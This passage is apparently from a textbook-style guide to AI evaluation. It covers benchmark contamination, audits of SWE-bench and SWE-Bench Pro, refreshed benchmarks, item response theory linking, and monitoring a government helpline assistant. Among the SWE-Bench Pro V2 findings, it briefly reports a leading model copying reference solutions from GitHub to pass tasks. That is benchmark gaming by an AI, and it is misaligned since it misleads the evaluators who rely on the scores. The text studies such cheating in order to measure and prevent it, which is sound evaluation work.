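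The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The lower figure doesn't estimate how ERNIE would have scored without the leak, because it would have solved some of the leaked items anyway. The published figures imply that ERNIE answered 92% of the leaked GSM8K items correctly and 86% of the rest. If ERNIE hadn't trained on the rest and they were equally hard, the leak added about five points to its GSM8K score, but marking the leaked items wrong lowers that score by 74 points. The leak may have added more than five points, because ERNIE may also have trained on items it didn't recite.

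The same team looked for signs of leaks in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. On 9 of 63 tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench, the output of Kimi K3.1 Pro included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for the older Kimi K3. Because a language model identified these cases and an agent can sometimes guess a sensible requirement, the difference between the two versions is more informative than any single case.

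For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. The test assumes that a clean model, one that has not seen the question, could not guess the exact wording of a wrong answer. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT guessed 52% of the hidden MMLU options exactly and GPT-4 guessed 57%. But a clean model could complete a pattern such as 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the evaluator needs to know how often clean models guess correctly on similar new questions. Islam and colleagues found lower guessing rates for FLAME's new questions than for three older benchmarks. The test also misses leaks in which only the question and the right answer entered the training data.

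The result depends heavily on the rule for counting a match. Reddy M and Karmakar tried several on the same 513 MMLU questions:

| Rule for flagging a question | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Web search finds at least 30% of its eight-word n-grams and the right answer | 13.8% |
| Model restores a hidden wrong option exactly (average of six models) | 14.2% |
| Model restores at least half of the option's words, or a word missing from the question | 72.5% |

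They interpret the 72.5% as evidence that models have memorized most of the questions. But language models learn to fill in missing words in any text, so a high success rate is weak evidence of a leak. The web search only shows which questions are online, not whether any model trained on them.

### How much leaks raise scores

To measure the effect of a leak, researchers deliberately insert test items into training data. They then compare the trained model's scores with those of a clean model, or its scores on the inserted items with its scores on items they left out. They can't just observe finished models, because they couldn't separate the effect of a leak from the difficulty of the leaked items.

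In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on data containing 4 to 144 copies of each leaked question. With about 20 training tokens per parameter ("Chinchilla-optimal"), four copies raised a 774-million-parameter model's accuracy from 49% to 65%. The effect faded with further training on new text. In a small model, even the effect of 144 copies disappeared after additional training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. They also inserted four copies of each question into the training data of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, which gained 17 points on average. Continuing training for 13% of the remaining time removed 87% of that gain.

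Many current models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so a few copies of a test item early in training may do little harm. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found strong forgetting, but 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after the same amount of further training.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that the effect of leaked test items on scores can seem to disappear and then return after further training. They put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items into the first 2 billion of 25 billion training tokens. By the end, the contaminated models did about as well as clean ones. They then trained both on clean examples of the same tasks, and the contaminated models scored about 2 to 4 points higher in most cases. When this later training used example solutions, the contaminated models had an advantage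 only on the leaked benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on similar benchmarks that had not leaked, so part of the gain was real improvement. The differences are small, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs.

It may take more leaked copies to raise scores on tasks that need long written answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) inserted up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, into training data. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but around 100 copies raised them almost to the maximum. The gains vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which suggests that the models had memorized the answers. But the models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without a leak. Larger models might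 learn something more general from the same items.

Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments suggest that they can. The team trained Olmo 3 on copies of half a benchmark's items, along with worked solutions from a stronger model, then tested it on both halves.

| Training material | Accuracy before | Copied half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, reworked copies | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
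| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, reworked copies | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. An evaluator who compared leaked items with clean ones would have found an effect of 0.6 points for the exact copies and concluded that the leak was harmless. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the 70% on the 800 non-overlapping items could be inflated in the same way.

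Some of the gain may come from training on good solutions. Training on reworked copies of MBPP items also raised the model's HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, so the model had apparently become better at programming. For MuSR, the score on a related test stayed flat, but Olmo's results on that test were already close to chance, so it could hardly have shown an improvement.

The team also tested four reworked copies of each leaked item among 10,000 training examples, which it considers a realistic amount of contamination. Accuracy on the MuSR items without copies rose by 10 to 11 points in three models compared with clean training. However, the rate of four in 10,000 comes from MBPP, and the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data it searched. The experiment shows that small amounts of contamination can matter in late training, but 10 points is not a typical inflation for published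 MuSR scores.

### Preventing leaks

Developers can filter test items out of the corpus before training. This works for exact copies if they apply the filter to every dataset, but even careful developers make mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic benchmark ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error that its developers have since fixed. Filters are much worse at removing semantic duplicates. Five published or standard methods together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates. Combined with two methods designed for code, the same five removed only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. A filter strict enough to catch the rest would also delete a lot of ordinary code.

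A canary string is a long random string that a benchmark's builder puts in every file of the benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. If a model can write out the string, it has almost certainly trained on a copy of one of those files or a page that quotes the string. But the method depends on developers' cooperation, and it fails when someone copies a question without the string.

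Builders can also encrypt the files or publish the questions without answers. Encryption keeps crawlers from reading the files, but people can decrypt them and post the contents elsewhere. If builders withhold the answers, others can still solve the questions and publish the solutions. Neither measure protects questions that an evaluator sends to a company's model, because the company receives the text and may keep it.

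Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose withholding the text of benchmark questions. When a language model reads a prompt, it calculates internal numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to write the response. The benchmark's builder would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish these numbers, along with one further internal state and the reference answer. Other models could then answer the question, but developers could not train on it in the ordinary way, which requires the text. For this to work, recovering the text must be impractical, the model must respond as it would to the original question, and evaluators must be able to translate the numbers for use in other models.

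This is still a proposal, and the first condition looks hard to meet. In a standard model, the values in the first layer depend only on the token at each position, so anyone with the anchor model could calculate them for every token in the vocabulary and look up the matches to recover the question. Translation is also a problem, because a low score could mean that the model is weak or that the translation lost information. For now, keeping the questions private is safer.

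### When an audit finds nothing

An audit may find no contamination because there is none or because the test is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate the smallest leak that an audit is likely to detect. For a test with a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting the leak,

smallest detectable share of items ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

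where m is the number of items tested and e is the average difference between the detector's scores for seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. With 600 items and e = 0.5, the smallest detectable share is 20%, or about 120 items. The same audit would miss a leak of 60 items about two times out of three. With a weaker signal of e = 0.2, half of the benchmark would have to leak.

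The formula is only a rough guide, because the sample sizes it gave were unreliable in all nine cases that passed the validity checks. Shihab and colleagues recommend simulating the actual test instead. To estimate e, the auditor needs similar items that the model is known to have seen and others that it has not seen.

A negative result also applies only to the forms of leak that the test can detect. An n-gram search can miss translated test items, and an item-order test can miss scattered questions. The result can also depend on when the model is tested. The contaminated models in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment looked clean at the end of pretraining, but later training brought back signs of the leak. A useful audit report therefore states which data and model version were examined, which forms of leak the test covered, and the smallest leak it would probably have found. Zarzecki and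 colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still more reliable than any statistical test.

The department has not given the contractor its 600 helpline questions, but officers may have based some of them on old case files that the contractor uses for training. The department should ask for the contractor's training files and search them on its own computers, first for n-grams they share with the questions and then for passages close in meaning. It can't search the foundation model's corpus, so its best protection there is to write new questions and keep them private, as outside bodies do when they test models on sequestered data.

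## Keeping a benchmark current and deciding when to retire it

A benchmark can become less informative even if nobody edits it. This happens in four main ways, each with its own warning sign.

| Problem | Sign | Helpline example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Leading models all score near the top and differ by less than the margin of error | Every candidate model gets 97% to 99% |
| Leaked items | New models do better on old items than on equally hard new ones | The assistant does well on last year's pension questions but not on fresh ones |
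| Outdated answers | A rule or fact behind the answer key has changed | The income limit for widows' pensions falls to 8,000 rupees |
| Outdated tasks | Recent requests differ in kind from the test items | A tenth of messages concern a new housing benefit that the test leaves out |

The department can catch outdated answers by recording the rule each answer is based on and checking the affected items whenever a rule changes. Looking for model answers that differ from the key is less reliable, because a model that learned the old rule will give the same outdated answer as the key.

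Leaks are harder to notice because nearly all items get easier as models improve. Organizations that test people track each question's difficulty over time, and *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) treats a change as a possible sign that test takers have seen the question. Model evaluators should instead look for items that become easier much faster than similar ones.

### Measuring saturation

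In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. Their index depends on the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best model's:

index = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high saturation.

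That count depends on a debatable choice to calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with n items had only √n, which is meant to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. For a 500-item benchmark with scores of 80% and 75%, this gives an index of 0.85, while the ordinary standard error would give 0.03. Switching to the ordinary formula barely changed the order of the benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

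The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. If the top five models all score about 20%, the benchmark doesn't separate them, but they have plenty of room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. They found no evidence that private test sets saturate more slowly than public ones, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Keeping a test set private protects against leaks, but models can still improve until the benchmark is too easy for them.

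A benchmark that is too easy for the leading models may still be useful for comparing others. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) aimed for questions on which the models of August 2026 would score 47% to 75%. Seven weeks later, the best of 108 models scored 91.6% on one of its tests, but the median score was 45.4%.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. But if a fifth of the tasks are impossible to pass, 80% is the highest possible score. Something close to this happened with SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks.

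### How SWE-bench turns repository history into tasks

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, notes that 850 of them come from a single project, the web framework Django. On GitHub, a user reports a problem as an "issue", and a developer proposes a fix in a "pull request", often with tests. The builders turned this history into tasks as follows:

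1. Find a pull request that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests.
2. Restore the code to its state before the fix.
3. Run the tests on the code before and after the fix. Tests that fail before and pass after check the fix itself. Tests that pass both times check that nothing else has broken.
4. Give the model the issue and the old code, but not the tests.
5. Apply the model's change, called a patch, and run both sets of tests. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

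This method supplies realistic tasks with little extra work, since developers have already written the fixes and tests. However, they wrote each test to check one particular fix, so it may reject other correct ones.

To remove unfair tasks, OpenAI had 93 professional developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, according to *RealSWE* (2026). Three people judged each task, and OpenAI published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Some reported scores cover fewer than 500 tasks. Epoch AI excludes 16 that don't run reliably on its systems, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be between 71.6% and 76.2% on the full set.

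### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

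In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was for a tool to recognize Python type hints, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality the task didn't mention. One pull request had fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

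The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The true share of flawed tasks could be somewhat higher than 16%, since OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the maximum score would be about 84%, so a score of 80.9% would leave little room for improvement.

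But models did pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue did not ask for. The model's reasoning included a statement that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. It could have learned this from Django's documentation instead of a copy of the task, but either way it had an advantage it would lack on an unfamiliar project.

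OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task to check what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced reference fixes or exact details from the descriptions of some tasks. These examples are strong evidence of contamination, but they don't show how much it raised the scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

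### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 projects in several programming languages, and people added lists of requirements to the original issues to make the tests fair. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random tasks. The audit drew on analysis by Claude, and the most common fault was lenient tests. One task was to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests required an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of", so a correct solution would fail.

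OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, while five engineers reviewed the same tasks in parallel. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the audit may have missed some faults.

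In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University later checked both benchmarks for faulty tests that require something the task doesn't specify. They had two AI models read each task and its tests without seeing the reference fix, and flagged the task if both models concluded that some reasonable fix would fail.

| Audit | Tasks examined | Share judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
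| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard tasks from Verified | 59.4% of the 138 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 flagged tasks from Pro | 27% (agents) or 34% (engineers) of all 731 |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 500 tasks in Verified | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 731 public tasks in Pro | 35% |

In a validation test, Aggarwal and Hu's method caught 89% of the tasks that human audits had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of sound ones. But at least 90% of the top 30 coding systems had solved each of the sound tasks, so the method may raise more false alarms on harder tasks.

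The researchers then had a model loosen the tests for flagged tasks in Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. If all of those patches are correct, the top 30 systems' scores should be up to 12 points higher. However, when the model had to loosen tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed too. This suggests loosening lets some wrong patches through, so the real correction is probably smaller than 12 points.

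### The repaired version and its rivals

Scale AI and Reflection AI responded in October 2026 with a corrected benchmark, which Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected faults. They could add missing requirements to a task's instructions, but they discarded tasks with faulty tests instead of rewriting the tests to match the instructions. A second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference fix had to solve each revised task from its new instructions.

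66% of the original tasks were repaired or removed, about twice the share that OpenAI estimated were broken. Much of the difference comes from 228 repairs that mainly corrected the grading setup, such as scripts that tested a whole project when only one part mattered.

Dan and colleagues also made cheating harder. One leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks once the team blocked access to GitHub. Agents taking the new test can connect only to the model they run on. The grader then applies each agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project, so changes the agent makes elsewhere on the computer don't affect the score.

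The repaired benchmark was close to saturation from the start. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, failing four, and the weakest of 11 systems solved 87.2%. The rise from 80.3% to 99.4% does not measure progress, because both the models and the tasks had changed. In one task, for example, the hidden test required an app's name without its ".app" ending. No system solved the task until this was added to the instructions, and then all five did.

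Dan and colleagues offer a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. The subset separates weak systems from strong ones well but has too few tasks to rank the top four. The new procedure also does not prevent models from reproducing fixes from their training data.

Some users had already switched to another benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026. After the switch, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But DeepSWE also has faults. *TestJack* (2026) found that the instructions for 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks left out a requirement.

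Adding every requirement to the instructions makes grading fairer but the task less realistic. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* cites a SWE-Bench Pro instruction 6,008 characters long, unlike what most people would send a coding assistant. For Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), by contrast, engineers wrote 100 new change requests, with a median length of 148 words, and a grader for each that gives partial credit. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also had to sort sample patches correctly, including alternative solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat. Seventy-six tasks remain private. The best model scored 67.3% on the 100 tasks, which Pigott selected because they were difficult for current models.

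### Refreshed benchmarks

A refreshed benchmark regularly replaces old items with newer ones. This prevents leaks only if each item is dated after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. Tan and colleagues apply the same principle to held-out text.

LiveBench has questions that a program can grade, in six areas including mathematics, coding and data analysis. According to its documentation, the questions change completely every six months, and the builders delay publishing the latest set. An early title called the benchmark "contamination-free", while the conference version says "contamination-limited", which is more accurate because even unpublished questions can leak during testing.

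SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, applies SWE-bench's method to new pull requests. Its team tests every model with the same basic agent software and runs each task several times. On the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard, users can choose a range of task dates, and a red mark appears if any of those tasks are older than the model's release. The release date is a cautious threshold because the training cutoff comes earlier and is often uncertain.

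The January 2026 set had 48 tasks and the February set had 57. The team has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports 110 new tasks for March, April and part of May. Harbor, a platform for running such tests, lists 860 tasks in total.

Small task sets make the scores imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of the February tasks, with a standard error of 0.66 points listed on the leaderboard. That error is too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is about 6 points for 57 tasks.

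### Why new items break a trend

Changes to a benchmark can look like progress. SWE-rebench tested these six models in both months:

| Model | January 2026 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
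| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |

The tasks were new, and SWE-rebench had also removed an 80-step limit, dropped a worked example from the prompt and added missing function names to some tasks. The scores alone don't show how much each change contributed.

On the February tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 64.4%, slightly more than its successor, GPT-5.4, which scored 62.8%. Comparing GPT-5.4's February score with GPT-5.2's January score would instead make GPT-5.4 look almost 12 points better.

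The simplest way to link two versions of a benchmark is to run the same "anchor" systems on both. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) suggests presenting the versions as one series only if the anchors' scores shift by similar amounts and their ranking stays stable. The SWE-rebench sets fail this test because GLM-5 gained 7 points more than Kimi K2 Thinking and overtook it.

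### Linking versions with item response theory

Versions can also share items. Item response theory, which test designers developed to compare people who answered different questions, then makes it possible to put the scores on one scale. Its simplest form has the same equation as NIST's mixed model, with ability a and difficulty d. A common extension adds the item's discrimination, k:

log(p / (1 − p)) = k × (a − d)

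Discrimination (k) is how sharply an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, its chance of a right answer is 73% when k = 1 and 88% when k = 2. When k is close to 0, strong and weak models do about equally well. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that many such items have wrong answer keys, so items with a low k are worth checking.

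Suppose last year's helpline assistant scored 80% on the old test. This year's test keeps 150 of the old items and adds 450 new ones. The new assistant gets 88% of the old items and 70% of the new ones right, for a total of 74.5%. This is lower than its predecessor's score, possibly because the new items are harder. For simplicity, assume every old item has difficulty 0, every new item has the same unknown difficulty, and k = 1.

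1. The old assistant's ability is log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39.
2. The new assistant's ability, from the shared items, is log(0.88/0.12) = 1.99.
3. On the new items, the new assistant's 70% means that a − d = log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. Their difficulty is therefore 1.99 − 0.85 = 1.14.
4. On the new items, the old assistant would have a − d = 1.39 − 1.14 = 0.25, which gives a score of 56%.
5. On the whole new test, it would score 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 56% = 62%.

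The fair comparison is between 62% and 74.5%, so the new assistant has improved by 12.5 points. In practice, the evaluator estimates a separate difficulty for each item.

This link is weak. The 88% comes from only 150 items and has a margin of error of about 5 points. With that error alone, the old assistant's estimated score on the new items could be anywhere from about 41% to 66%. The shared items are also the oldest, so they are the most likely to have leaked. A leak would make the new assistant look more able and the new items look harder than they are.

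The department can check both problems by running the old assistant on the 450 new items. A score near 56% would support the calculation. If the old assistant scored about 70%, the two assistants would be equally good on new questions, and a leak could explain the apparent gain on the old ones. An evaluator can rerun an old model only if it is still available, so the department should keep working copies of a few old systems.

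Shared items also need to mean the same thing in both versions. The widow's question can't link the two versions if a new income limit has changed its answer. To compare languages, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least as anchors. The department could choose its shared items in a similar way.

The same approach can link whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so that a trend can continue after individual tests saturate. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) links successive versions of Artificial Analysis's tests through models with scores from several periods. One version of GPT-4o, for example, has 17 results from 2024 to 2026. Such scales assume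 that one overall ability explains most of the scores. Desai and colleagues found this to be a reasonable approximation for knowledge and reasoning but a poor one for safety.

### A rule for correcting, replacing and retiring a test

1. **Freeze each release.** Give it a number that covers the items, keys, grader and software, and compare scores only within that release unless there is evidence linking it to another. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, follows this rule and issues a new release for every correction.
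2. **Correct openly.** When rescoring saved responses, warn users that the scores may have changed. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a release of the customer service benchmark τ²-bench that changed the grading of 14 of its 50 airline tasks without such a warning. Regrading 800 old runs changed 77 results and reversed the order of two models.
3. **Link before replacing.** Keep some items from the old version and run several old systems on the new one. If their scores shift unevenly, start a new trend line.
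4. **Publish the evidence.** Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail with the known faults, the checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.
5. **Retire the test from a particular use.** Stop ranking leading models with it once their differences fall within the margin of error or most of their remaining failures come from faulty tasks. Stop using it as evidence of ability if leaks could explain the scores, and stop using it to predict performance in service if the tasks no longer match what users ask.

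A test that can no longer rank the best models may still have other uses. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce results from scientific papers. Once agents came close to perfect scores, their work exposed errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. After corrections, the best agent still scored 100%, but the benchmark showed how much the software around a model matters. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with one agent program and 51% with another.

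For the helpline, a score of 99% on a sound and current test would be good news. The department should keep running the test on every new version of the assistant, because a sudden drop would show that an update had broken something. The department should replace the whole test if the contractor gains access to the questions.

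## Monitoring a deployed model with records of its use

A deployed assistant soon produces more conversations than staff can read, and none of them has reference answers to grade against. Whoever monitors the assistant has to decide what to record, which conversations to review and how to judge them.

### What to record

For each conversation, the helpline's system should save the messages, the time, the language, and which versions of the model, instructions and benefit rules were in use. It should also save what happened next, such as whether the person asked for an officer. Staff who find a bad reply need these details to trace its cause.

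The record should name the model that actually answered. In August 2026, a ChatGPT user reported on OpenAI's forum that a request for GPT-5.6 had gone to GPT-5.5-mini without notice, and that only technical data from the server revealed the switch (*Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, 2026).

People should know before they start a conversation that staff may read it. The helpline can say so in its first message, in both languages, and let them refuse. If people with sensitive problems refuse more often, the remaining records will underrepresent those problems, so the department should count refusals by language and benefit.

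A program can replace names, telephone numbers and identity numbers with neutral labels before anyone reads the text. It should leave ages and incomes in place, because the right answer depends on them. But a 58-year-old widow with an income of 9,000 rupees may be easy to recognize in a small village. Rao and colleagues cite a similar warning that a third party might identify users of AI agents from timestamps and details of their activities. The department should therefore limit who can read the records and delete them after a fixed period.

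### Random and targeted samples

A random sample represents all conversations, but most of the sample will be harmless. Reviewers find more failures per hour in a targeted sample, such as conversations in which people complain, repeat a question or mention a known risk.

Suppose the assistant sometimes tells people to pay a fee when they apply for a benefit, although every application is free. Of about 12,500 conversations a week, 500 mention payment. Reviewers read 100 of these and find the mistake in two. They also read 200 of the other 12,000 and find no mistakes.

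The plain average, two in 300 or 0.67%, is misleading because the reviewers read a fifth of the conversations about payment but only one in 60 of the rest. Weighting the two groups by size, as in a stratified test, gives

(500 × 2% + 12,000 × 0%) / 12,500 = 0.08%

Finding no failures in a sample of 200 is weak evidence that the other conversations are free of the mistake, though. If 1.5% of them contained it, there would be 180 more failures a week, and a sample of 200 would still miss them all about one time in 20. Targeting also finds only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of, so the department needs both samples.

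### How many conversations it takes to see a rare behavior

If a behavior occurs in a share p of conversations, independently each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample needs about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. In general, for a behavior that occurs at rate p, the sample needs about 3/p conversations. If reviewers find no cases in n randomly sampled conversations, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For example, if they review 200 random conversations each week for a year and find no cases, they can rule out only rates above about one in 3,500.

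The helpline handles 300,000 conversations in six months. These would contain three cases on average, enough to show that the behavior exists but not to measure how common it is. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the department would need about 96 cases, which would take 16 years to collect. Only services with many millions of conversations can measure rates this low from their own traffic.

Real cases are often not independent, since one person may make the same request 20 times, so a sample from many people is more informative than an equally large sample from a few heavy users.

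### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Staff can't read 300,000 conversations, so a program or a model has to grade them first. A grader's sensitivity is the share of failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound conversations that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that a grader for the fee mistake has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, and that the true prevalence is 0.1%. A month of 50,000 conversations then looks like this:

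| | Fee mistake | No fee mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 250 | 295 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 49,700 | 49,705 |
| Total | 50 | 49,950 | 50,000 |

The grader flags 0.59% of conversations, almost six times the true failure rate, and only about 15% of its flags are correct. Sound conversations outnumber failures by 999 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the flags. For a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the same grader would raise about three true flags for every 1,500 false ones.

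An evaluator who knows both error rates can recover the true prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.5895% + 99.5% − 100%) / (90% + 99.5% − 100%) = 0.0895% / 89.5% = 0.1%.

For rare failures, the correction depends heavily on the specificity. The prevalence estimated from the same flags would be 0.21% if specificity were 99.6%, but below zero if it were 99.4%. To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, officers would have to check about 19,000 sound conversations by hand.

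Having officers read the flagged conversations is easier. At five minutes each, the 295 flags take about 25 hours a month. The officers confirm 45 failures, and dividing by the sensitivity gives an estimated total of 45 / 0.9 = 50, or 0.1% of conversations. This estimate does not depend on the specificity. The officers should also read some unflagged conversations, without knowing which were flagged, because people who expect a failure are more likely to see one.

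The sensitivity is harder to check, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would contain only 0.1 missed failures on average. The department can instead mix in 100 invented conversations that contain the mistake. If the grader flags 90 of them, the month's failures number between 47 and 54, given the margin of error on the sensitivity. But invented mistakes may be more obvious than real ones, in which case the true sensitivity is lower and the real number of failures is higher.

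### Alerts and new test items

In this example, officers confirm about 11 failures in an average week. If the underlying rate stays the same, chance alone produces 20 or more in about 1.2% of weeks, so an alert set at 20 would give a false alarm about once in 20 months. If the rate doubled, the alert would go off in the first week 73% of the time. A department with 20 such alerts for different problems would get, on average, a false alarm about every four weeks.

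Some failures, such as revealing one person's records to another, call for action after a single case. The department should decide in advance who investigates each alert and when to switch back to an earlier version. A participant in a NIST workshop said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly.

A confirmed failure can become a test item. An officer removes the personal details but keeps the wording that may have caused the mistake, then writes an answer key for a second officer to check. The department can give half of these items to the contractor and withhold the rest, to test whether a repair also works on cases the contractor hasn't seen. The logs can also supply a benchmark of ordinary requests, as at T-Tech, or old conversations to replay with a new model before its release.

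### Clio and the clustering of conversations

Graders look for problems that someone has already described. To find unexpected ones, Anthropic built Clio, a system that groups similar conversations so that analysts can study patterns without reading the conversations themselves. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarizes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done, and leaves out private information.
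2. A program turns the summaries into embeddings and sorts them with k-means clustering, which puts each summary in the group whose average is nearest.
3. The program discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private information.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that reveals private information.
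6. The system arranges the groups from broad to narrow, and analysts browse them on a map or in a list.

For the helpline, one group might be "People whose payments stopped after they moved house", listed with its share of conversations and its growth rate. If no test item covered moving house, this would reveal the gap.

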